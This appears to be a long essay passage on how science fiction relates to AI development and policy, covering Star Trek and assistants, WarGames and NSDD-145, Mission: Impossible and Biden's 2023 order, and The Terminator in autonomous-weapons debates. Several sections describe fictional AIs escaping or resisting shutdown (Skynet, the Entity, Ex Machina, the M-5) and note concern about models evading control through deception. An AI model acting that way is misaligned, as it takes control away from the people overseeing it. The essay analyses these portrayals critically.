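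The sixth role is the closest to an expectation about AI, and Dillon's examples for it involve machines that act without waiting for orders, such as the Culture's Minds, which run a civilisation. At least some of the researchers had therefore read about AIs far more independent than the *Enterprise*'s computer. Dillon mentions *Star Trek* only in connection with career choice, citing a television documentary in which scientists and engineers talk about the series.

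### Less able than a 2026 model

Andrés Guadamuz, who writes the TechnoLlama blog, argued in July 2026 that fictional machines are weak because capable ones would solve the plot. He was responding to a post by Andrew Curran about why AI in science fiction often can't do things that real AI can already do. Guadamuz (2026) agreed, and wrote that most fictional AI is "dumber and less useful than any frontier AI model in 2026". In one of his main examples, *Star Trek*, he imagines the ship's computer immediately working out every possible scenario for a fight with the Borg, the half-machine enemies of *The Next Generation*. The crew would then have nothing left to decide.

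He applies the same reasoning to humanlike robots. TechnoLlama says the main thing about a character like Data is that it is "never too capable, just a bit different". This is true of most episodes but not all. In "Brothers" (1990), a signal from his creator makes Data seize the *Enterprise* alone. He imitates Picard's voice, locks the crew out with a long password and sets the ship's course. Data has the same abilities in the other episodes, but the writers have him use them on the captain's behalf.

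Guadamuz also names some exceptions. In Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006), AIs are mostly expert assistants that help people research, translate and organise information. In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995), an electronic book teaches a girl by talking with her and inventing stories to suit her. Guadamuz thinks both come close to real AI. Both writers included capable machines by having the machines help with part of a problem while people do the rest.

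His comparison with current models is too broad. No 2026 model can fly a starship or learn an alien language in an afternoon, and if Moriarty is really conscious, the ship's computer has done something nobody knows how to do. The comparison works better for long, difficult intellectual work, and mathematics is a good test.

In "The Royale" (1989), Picard tells his first officer that people have been trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for 800 years. He works on it himself for pleasure, and finds it humbling that his advanced civilisation can't solve a puzzle left by a Frenchman who had no computer. Picard has a very good computer, but he never suggests giving it the problem. The scene went out of date in 1994, when Andrew Wiles completed a proof. In an earlier episode, "Wolf in the Fold" (1967), Spock does give the ship's computer a maths problem. He orders it to calculate pi to the last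 digit, to keep it busy while the crew drives a murderous entity out of it.

The real example began on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI staff heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They gave all the open ones to groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can:

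1. Staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that would prove flows always stay smooth, and gave other groups the versions that would disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without friction. This surprised the staff, who moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the result.
3. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
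4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model needed 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of more than eight a second. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. The method also relied heavily on human work, above all that of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the general strategy over several years. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI on closely related problems. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers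 nor its agents saw that work before it was released.

The example supports Guadamuz. Four days is about as long as the crew has in many episodes, and a captain who could put 10,000 tireless experts on a problem would rarely need a brilliant idea from the engineer. A screenwriter would also find it much harder to dramatize 2.7 million messages between programs than to show La Forge having an idea.

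OpenAI's staff still chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided which ideas to share, much as Picard assigns work to his officers. The agents did far more unsupervised work than the ship's computer ever does, but they did not pick their own goal.

### An aim or a forecast

A critic could argue that *Star Trek* taught builders to expect too little autonomy. In the examples that Amazon and Google staff gave, a person wants something small and the machine provides it. Scott Huffman, an engineering director at Google, imagined asking where to have dinner and hearing about an Italian restaurant. Singhal imagined a search engine that would suggest lunch before he asked. Neither example involves a machine working unsupervised for four days. People who plan for a machine that does small tasks might test whether its answers are correct but neglect what it does unsupervised.

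The best reply is that these people were describing what they wanted to build. They called the ship's computer an "ideal", a "vision" and a "north star". A company can want to sell a helpful tool without predicting that all AI will remain one. Companies also had commercial reasons to want such a tool. Customers, for example, are more likely to put a microphone in the kitchen if the device acts only when they ask.

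The forecasts that builders made were about how soon the tool would work. Singhal predicted in 2013 that within three years people would ask Google's machine a question at least twice a day and expect the right answer. Limp said it would take years, if not decades, to reach the *Star Trek* computer, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon SVP On Alexa And The ‘Star Trek’ Connection*. By 2026 people could talk to AI models that answered open questions, translated text and analysed data, so "decades" was too cautious. Limp could easily have based that estimate on the daily difficulties of building Alexa rather than on fiction.

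The critic would need different evidence, such as a planning document showing that a team ruled out autonomous AI because its members pictured AI as a ship's computer. Amazon and Google staff said nothing close to this in public. Before *Star Trek* was first broadcast, Alan Turing and I. J. Good had also both written about machines that would surpass people, so the field already had a picture of AI as more than a tool.

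Anyone who grew up on the original series may also have seen the M-5 take over the *Enterprise*. Builders could have preferred the ship's regular computer because they thought an autonomous one was possible and dangerous. In that case, they would not have been expecting too little of AI. This is only a guess, because neither Bezos nor Singhal mentioned the M-5 when they explained what they wanted to build.

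## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two presidents

While Jeff Bezos and Amit Singhal wanted to build a machine they saw in *Star Trek*, two American presidents watched films about machines that nobody would want. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his top general whether it could happen. Fifteen months later he signed the first presidential directive on computer security. Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. Journalists have credited each film with the policy that followed. The case for *WarGames* is much stronger than the case for *Mission: Impossible*, though people usually overstate it.

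### Two dangers in one film

In *WarGames*, many US missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a drill. An official at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, persuades the government to replace the officers with a computer that constantly simulates wars. David Lightman, a teenager trying to find a games company's computer, has his modem dial one phone number after another and reaches this one instead. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer keeps playing after he disconnects, fills NORAD's screens with a simulated Soviet attack, and starts working out the codes to launch real missiles.

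People then make the decisive choices. The computer's creator persuades the general in charge not to retaliate against missiles that exist only on his screens. Lightman gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates nuclear wars, finds that nobody wins those either, and stops. As in Kirk's argument with the M-5, the ending depends on a machine that can learn the right lesson in time. A viewer could come away worried about hackers, computers that control missiles, or both.

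Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, had learned from a hacker friend that a modem could find other modems by dialling every number in an area, but they doubted that a military computer would be connected to public phone lines. Lasker lived near RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and staff there put him in touch with the engineer Willis Ware. According to Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Ware had helped to design NORAD's software. He told the writers that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

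Ware had been warning about such weaknesses since April 1967, shortly before the Defense Department launched the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. He argued in a paper that computers in separate rooms were fairly safe, but that once many people could connect from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move around freely. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that the paper annoyed the network's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, who begged his superior not to impose a security requirement. Roberts compared this to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers.

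### From Camp David to NSDD-145

Lasker, whose parents had often had the Reagans to dinner, also arranged through Nancy Reagan's office for the president to see the film, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log, confirms that the Reagans watched it at Camp David on June 4, the day after it opened. They had watched *Return of the Jedi* two days earlier.

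Kaplan reconstructed what followed from interviews with participants and documents in Reagan's presidential library:

1. On June 8, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms. He put down his index cards, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"
2. Vessey took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.
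3. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think".
4. Officials produced a series of memos and studies, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145.

Some of the lawmakers hid smiles while Reagan talked. He had called for laser weapons against Soviet missiles less than three months earlier, and many people thought that idea was science fiction too. If a junior official had brought up a film, the discussion might have ended there, but Vessey could hardly ignore the president.

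Records from the time confirm that Reagan met members of Congress about arms control, but not that he asked the question. The official log lists a meeting with congressional leaders on arms talks on June 8, and two other arms-control meetings with members of Congress on June 7. In his *Diary Entry* for June 8, Reagan (1983) mentioned the meeting, a basketball team and his poll figures, but not the film. A short diary leaves out a great deal, though he did sometimes record how a film affected him. That October, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, "left me greatly depressed".

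In the White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), Reagan warned that foreign nations were making extensive use of technology for breaking into electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too, but the directive does not mention teenagers. He set up a cabinet-level steering group and made the NSA's director responsible for examining government systems for weaknesses and approving security standards.

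Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. Its text only directs the government to encourage and advise private companies, and to assist them where appropriate. Many in Congress still distrusted the NSA, a secretive agency barred from spying on Americans. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas promoted a law, passed in 1987, that overrode this part of the directive. According to an NSA history, the law gave the Commerce Department control over computer security except in classified work. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) dates the president's revised directive to July 1990.

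### A rewrite that may have been coming anyway

The NSA's history explains NSDD-145 without mentioning *WarGames*. The causes it lists are Soviet interception of American communications, security problems at the Moscow embassy, fears about computer break-ins, and the exposure of a spy ring run by John Walker, a Navy communications specialist. The last can't be right, because Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. The history is more useful on the politics. Agencies had been fighting over communications security since Jimmy Carter's presidency, and White House staff led by Kenneth deGraffenreid pushed hard to involve the NSA.

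The best evidence on timing is a draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). On a cover sheet dated September 7, 1983, a CIA official wrote that deGraffenreid had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and reviewed an NSA draft. The official noted that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy.

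Reagan's question may be why the new draft covered computers as well as phone lines. The staff may instead have planned the whole revision without it, because computers and telecommunications were merging, a reason Reagan gives in the final directive. The dates fit either explanation, and the CIA official mentions neither the film nor the question. Another possible influence came between the two dates, in August, when newspapers reported that young hackers in Milwaukee, known as the 414s, had broken into dozens of computer systems, including one at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

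Officials knew about the problem before Reagan did. Slayton (2021) traces the growth of US military expertise in this area back to the late 1960s. In an article first published in 1979, Schell (2013) complained that the nation had "nipped in the bud" promising work on a solution. Latham could answer within a week because he knew the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed other countries could do the same to the United States.

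*WarGames* therefore prompted the president to ask about something the government already knew. Ware's warning took sixteen years to reach the White House, and it got there through a screenwriter whose parents knew the Reagans. The social scientist David Kirby uses the term "The WarGames Effect" for cases where scientists advise on a film that then draws attention to their concerns. Many of the advisers Kirby studied wanted to scare the public into supporting their causes, but as far as Kaplan's account shows, Ware just answered the writers' questions.

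The film also influenced policy through Congress. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) describes how lawmakers watched clips of it at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking. Congress passed the first such federal law in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986. This is an example of an enabling effect, because the clips gave legislators a picture of a crime that few of them had seen. A House subcommittee also made its own recommendations on computer security, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly in line with them. Support for such a policy therefore went well beyond the people who had heard Reagan describe the film.

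### Why the policy took up the intruder

NSDD-145 deals with people who break into computers, but not with a computer that could start a war. Yet people at the screening remembered the machine. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?" He understood her to be asking how a computer malfunction could nearly cause a nuclear disaster. The directive's omission is therefore hard to explain by the film's human-centred plot, even though Lightman is on screen far more than the machine and is easier to remember.

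Weinberg thinks *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films changed the president's nuclear policies. A 2018 article in *The Washington Times* makes the same distinction.

Prior knowledge of hacking doesn't fully explain the choice either, because officials also knew that computers could give false warnings. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's warning system and looked like a Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused more false alarms. *The Brink*, the CIA's review of a book about the 1983 war scare, reports that Reagan had been stunned, apparently by mid-1982, to learn how fragile the nuclear warning and response system was.

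A better explanation is that Vessey took the question to Latham, a former NSA analyst, who answered it as a question about break-ins. The people who ran the warning system might have replied with a list of false alarms. Kaplan quotes Reagan as asking, "Could something like this really happen?", which could refer to either danger. The narrower question, whether someone could break into sensitive computers, is outside the quotation marks and is Kaplan's explanation of what Reagan meant. New America's article combines the two into a single quotation from Reagan.

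Officials also had a reason to treat the film's second danger as less urgent, because in reality only the president could order a nuclear attack and human crews still turned the keys. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, met the screenwriters during their research and liked their message about keeping people in charge. Lasker recalls him saying that the Defense Department was always trying to speed things up by taking humans "out of the loop", but that he slept well knowing he was in charge.

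David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film's writers, claimed to MEL Magazine that the government did change how launch decisions were made, and that "more humans were put in the loop" after Reagan saw the film. He names no order, date or weapon system, and nobody else in the oral history supports his claim. NSDD-145 doesn't mention launch rules, but a directive about information security wouldn't normally include them, so their absence doesn't settle whether he is right.

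In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments came about forty years after *WarGames*, and crediting the film with them would require evidence from the people who drafted them.

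### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped human control. In the opening minutes it tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. It can fake voices and images on any network, and every major government wants to control it. The writers keep the Entity mostly offstage and give it a human agent for the hero, Ethan Hunt, to fight. Hunt spends much of the film chasing the two halves of a metal key that could be used to control or destroy the Entity. Although the Entity could outthink whole governments, this plot lets one man take it on through physical action, such as a fight on the roof of a train.

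Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden at Camp David. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's remark was light, and Biden was already concerned. He had months of meetings on AI before the drafting began, and his cabinet and his science advisers each discussed it twice. In June 2023 he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

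Reed did not say when Biden watched the film. 99 WFMK, a Michigan radio station, says it was released on July 11, so Biden probably saw it after the June meeting, unless he had an advance copy. On July 21, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. The film could have affected later drafts of the order, which Biden and his aides finished reviewing in late October, but it is very unlikely to have prompted the decision to write the order.

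The story grew as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, goes further and reverses the order of events Reed described.

The order's contents don't suggest that the film influenced it either. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and it covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and work. It also told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien report that aides had shown Biden fake images of himself and his dog, and that he had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of audio. These experiences are a more direct source for the order than the film, though the Entity's faked voices could suggest a connection.

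The order's definition of the most powerful models does resemble the Entity, since it includes models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Vinge and others had been discussing that risk for decades, so the drafters did not need to get the idea from Mission: Impossible. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### A question and a directive

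The four checks on claims of influence separate the two cases clearly.

| Check | *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | *Dead Reckoning* and the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Is the convention in the film? | Yes. A teenager and a general end the crisis | Yes. One agent hunts for a key |
| Is there a specific matching belief? | Yes. Outsiders could break into military computers | Only loosely. Most of the order concerns other problems |
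| Does evidence trace it to the film? | Participants trace Reagan's question to it. Only the timing links it to the directive | An aide mentioned the film, but Biden's concern came first |
| Was the belief wrong? | No. Ware and Latham knew that it was true | Not on this evidence. Voice cloning was real, and experts disagreed about rogue AI |

The case for direct cause is much stronger for *WarGames* than for *Mission: Impossible*, but it covers only Reagan's question to Vessey about computer break-ins, which he would hardly have asked that week without the screening. White House staff might still have rewritten Carter's directive without the film, perhaps more slowly or without adding computers. The film probably helped bring about the new directive, because officials who had worried about the problem for years could now point to the president's interest. A memo from the summer of 1983 linking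 Vessey's answer to deGraffenreid's group would greatly strengthen the case that the film directly caused the directive. In Biden's case, no known decision depended on *Mission: Impossible*.

Neither case shows a story misleading a president, because neither passes the fourth check. Reagan learned something true from *WarGames*, and Lasker and Parkes had checked its most important detail, the open phone line, with Ware.

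## The Terminator in debates on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, campaigners, journalists and politicians have referred to *The Terminator* (1984) in arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed these weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028.

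Researchers have studied The Terminator's influence more directly than that of most other films. They have observed campaigners, run an experiment on the American public, and compared the first two Terminator films with what the United States told the UN.

### A robot on screen and a network behind it

In *The Terminator*, a machine with living skin over a metal skeleton arrives in Los Angeles in 1984 to murder a waitress, Sarah Connor. It looks human because its makers designed it to slip past guards into human hideouts. The director, James Cameron, also needed a villain an actor could play.

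Skynet, the military computer network that sent the machine, is not shown in the first two films, and characters describe it in only a few lines. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator explains that the US military gives Skynet the strategic defence decisions that humans used to make. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to switch it off. It then fires missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

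People remember Skynet's attack differently. *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI regulation from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, uses the plot as a thought experiment about officials who fail to notice a danger. In its version, Skynet attacks "before anyone in government realizes what has happened". That fits the first film, in which a soldier from the future says the network decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. In the second film, the operators notice the danger and try to turn Skynet off, but they can't. An official who took the second version seriously would worry less about detecting a dangerous system than about being able to stop it.

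Both films also depend on a human victory. Skynet sends a killer into the past only because a resistance army led by Sarah's son, John, defeats it in 2029. Skynet killed three billion people in a nuclear war, yet it loses to survivors hiding in the ruins. This closely resembles the war between heroes and robots that Nick Bostrom used to illustrate good-story bias.

Cameron included less humanlike weapons too. In the scenes set in 2029, uncrewed aircraft and tanks called Hunter-Killers search the rubble for survivors. They look much more like the armed drones of the 2020s than Arnold Schwarzenegger's character does, but few people picture them when they hear the film's name.

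### From embarrassment to campaign name

The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought scholars too often asserted a link between popular culture and world politics without observing it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading figures in the movement against autonomous weapons and spent two years observing its events.

She found that science fiction had opposite effects at different times. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had been warning about armed robots since 2007, and in 2009 he and three other academics founded a committee to press for controls on them. Established disarmament groups still kept away, partly because the subject sounded like science fiction. Their earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs had relied on the testimony of injured people, but nobody could point to a victim of a fully autonomous weapon. The association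 with science fiction had a disabling effect, because a group that warned about such weapons risked being laughed at.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The new coalition named itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, Conor Fortune (2013) described its London launch in April 2013 as having "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". A life-size talking robot stood outside Parliament with a robotics professor and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. *The Terminator* helped the campaigners because reporters could understand the subject at a glance, and the campaign got attention that a dispute about weapons law rarely attracts.

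*The Terminator* cannot explain why the groups changed their minds between 2009 and 2013, because the film hadn't changed. Two other things had. Human Rights Watch, which had a reputation that a handful of academics lacked, had taken up the issue, and years of American drone strikes had made armed robots seem less fanciful. With a respected organisation behind them, campaigners could risk joking about the issue. Science fiction affected how easily they could talk about autonomous weapons, but it wasn't their reason for opposing them.

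Carpenter's method suits studying how campaigners behaved, because she could watch them choose their words and ask them why. It is less suited to measuring how much the films mattered, because the people she interviewed were explaining their past decisions, and a campaign with a serious purpose has an interest in playing down Hollywood's influence. She also had no comparison with a similar campaign that wasn't associated with a famous film.

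Delegates from 87 countries spoke at the first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014, according to *The Skynet Factor*, Carpenter's article on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. Campaigners at the meeting made legal, moral and practical arguments and asked for "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. Much of the news coverage still added science fiction references, and one story ran with a stock photograph of Terminators attacking.

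The public may have already been worried about autonomous weapons and chosen *The Terminator* to express that worry. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) pointed out that American films and television series tell many different stories about robots that kill, and not all of them end in an uprising. If stories simply caused fears, such varied stories should have caused varied fears. She asked why the uprising had become the standard political reference, and suspected that people chose it because they were already uneasy about machines deciding whom to kill.

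### A thousand Americans and a list of films

Supporters of autonomous weapons had a simpler explanation, that campaigners were using Hollywood to scare people. Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at Amherst, tested this in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and asked which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots.

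The survey contained two experiments. Young and Carpenter varied whether a question called the weapons "killer robots", to see whether the name made people more hostile. They also had half the sample go through the list of films before giving an opinion on the weapons, and the other half afterwards. Going through the list first was meant to remind people of science fiction, and psychologists call such a reminder a prime.

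| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| "Killer robots" against a neutral name | No significant difference in opposition |
| Film questions first against film questions last | No significant difference across the whole sample |
| People who had seen many science fiction films against people who had seen few | Heavy viewers were more opposed |
| Heavy viewers asked about films first against heavy viewers asked last | Those asked first were more opposed still |

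Carpenter had found the same result for the name in a 2013 survey of another 1,000 Americans, described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. In that survey, 55% opposed letting machines make lethal decisions, and opposition was no higher when the question mentioned killer robots. Support for the campaign was also the same whether she used its real name or described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

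The null result is good evidence that the reminder did not change opinion greatly, but the experiment could have missed a shift of three or four points. If about 55% of people oppose the weapons, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 500 is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500), or about six percentage points in either direction.

The reminder was also a weak test of how films affect people over a lifetime. Young and Carpenter compared people who had been reminded of such films with people who answered the film questions last. By 2018 most American adults had lived with *The Terminator* for decades, and nobody in either group was new to the idea of a killer robot. The study's design supports the conclusion that one more mention of such fiction has no large effect, which is narrower than Young and Carpenter's claim that the fiction has no significant effect on the general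 population.

Young and Carpenter did not assign anyone to watch films, so the greater opposition among people who had seen many could have come from the films or from whatever made them choose those films. They did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among heavy viewers who saw the film list first is better evidence that thinking about science fiction changed some answers. But that group was small. If 100 of the 1,000 counted as heavy viewers, each half would contain only 50, and the margin of error would rise to about 20 points. The result needs repeating with a larger sample of heavy viewers.

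Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. People don't always know where their fears come from, but these reasons don't depend on Skynet, and critics can examine them.

Survey questions can still change opinion by giving people a reason for having the weapons, even though a frightening name did not. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who debated Carpenter's results in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), found that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

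A later survey seems to contradict Young and Carpenter. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States whether popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulating military AI. In the United States 51% said yes, as did 57% in India, while 51% in Japan were unsure.

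In the first survey, few people brought up science fiction when they explained their opinion of the weapons. In the second, half of Americans accepted that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. That question came after several others about stories of AI in war, so respondents had already spent a few minutes thinking about films. Bode and colleagues concede that their questions demanded a lot of introspection, and they did not set out to prove causes. Their 51% is the share of Americans who believe that stories influenced them, which may be quite different from the share who were influenced.

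Respondents to the same survey also chose which of four stories about military AI had shaped their thinking. Across the four countries, they chose dominance most often, ahead of the uprising of the machines. In this hopeful story, AI provides smarter weapons that can attack enemies and protect the people who made them.

### The Terminator as bodyguard

That hopeful story is in the second Terminator film, where Schwarzenegger's machine returns as the hero, sent by the resistance to protect ten-year-old John Connor from a more advanced model. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, two of the four researchers behind the survey, had asked in a 2023 study whether American officials told similar stories about real weapons.

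They worked in two stages. They first interpreted the first two films and listed the stories that these contain about intelligent machines. They then read the written contributions that the United States made to the UN weapons talks between 2014 and 2022 and looked for the same stories. What they found was mostly hopeful, and they called the figure at its centre the "machine guardian". It has three qualities, and *Terminator 2* has a scene for each:

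- **It protects people from physical harm.** The Terminator shields John from bullets with its own body.
- **It carries out human commands.** John orders it to stop killing people, and it shoots a guard in the leg instead.
- **It uses force with superhuman accuracy.** It fires a machine gun at a row of police cars, and its display reports no human casualties.

American diplomats made similar claims. In a working paper for the 2018 talks, they argued that autonomy in weapons could reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets more accurately and helping commanders know where civilians were. In another, they wrote that the weapons should carry out the intentions of the people in charge. The study therefore corrects a common assumption that anything drawn from *The Terminator* must help those who want a ban. Carpenter had also written about the "Good Terminator" in 2016.

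Watts and Bode looked for resemblances, so their method cannot show that the film influenced the diplomats. Similarity is the weakest grade of evidence for tracing a belief to a work. Any government would claim protection, obedience and accuracy for a new weapon. American officers praised laser-guided bombs for their accuracy during the Vietnam War, long before Cameron made either film. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued, based partly on surveys of troops in Iraq, that robots might follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers.

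Someone could test the link by reading what American officials wrote about guided missiles before 1991, or what countries with little interest in Hollywood wrote in the same talks. If those documents contain guardians too, the film adds little to the explanation. The choice of texts is another limit, because written contributions are the most formal thing a delegation produces and would leave out any jokes officials made about Skynet in conversation.

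### Films in the House of Lords

Politicians mention such films more freely. Three examples come from debates in the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, though all of those debates were about AI in general, not weapons.

On November 19, 2018, in a debate on a committee's report about AI, Lord Suri, a Conservative, complained that films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series show AI "getting out of control and surpassing its creators" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*). He hoped the report would create a more positive image. He also gave other causes for public mistrust, including the military ambitions of China and Russia. But he treated the fear of losing control as a problem of image and did not ask whether it was correct. Young and Carpenter's experiment, published that year, gave little support to the idea that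 films explained the public's mistrust, at least where weapons were concerned.

Lord Ranger, also a Conservative, is harder to classify. On March 22, 2024, he spoke about a private member's bill to create an AI regulator, supporting its aims but opposing a single regulator and new labelling rules. He recalled Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said that Hollywood had planted "seeds of fear and fascination" in his generation. Lynch (2024) quotes him as saying that films fanned the flames in the minds of engineers and "super-geeks", many of whom went on to found huge technology companies. That sounds like a claim about inspiration (Jeff Bezos and *Star Trek* are a similar case) at least as much as a complaint about scaremongering. The article's headline, *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear*, suggests instead that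 he blamed films for frightening people.

Lord Fairfax used fiction as a warning when he opened a short debate on controlling advanced AI on January 8, 2026. He had prepared his speech with help from ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill against superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026) records him recommending *Ex Machina*, in which, he said, "the AI does not allow the plug to be pulled out". That differs a little from the film, in which the android's maker intends to replace her with a newer version and she escapes by persuading a young man to unlock the doors. Fairfax's argument did not depend on the film, because the speech also gave better support, including a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control.

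Baroness Kidron, a film-maker, spoke a few minutes later without mentioning a film. She raised a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just given to the American company Palantir for software to support "critical operational decision-making". She argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible, no one can see clearly". She was worried about software that advises commanders, which is hard to picture as a robot.

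### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The diplomats in Geneva meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement on autonomous weapons, and a conference to review the treaty began on November 16. Most countries supported negotiations, which Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the meeting.

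Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account has a side, but it follows the text closely:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening all the operative wording was in square brackets, which mark text that countries have not agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
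3. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions.
5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The countries therefore have two more years to work on a text, but they haven't decided whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

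Løvold's account explains the result without reference to fiction. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, and the consensus rule lets them protect it. The same treaty's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently supports this explanation. Members adopted the ban under the same consensus rule, before any army had used the lasers widely, although a laser gun sounds at least as much like science fiction as an autonomous drone does. The governments that could have built such lasers were willing to give them up, but they are less willing to give up autonomy, which they expect to be useful in almost every kind of weapon.

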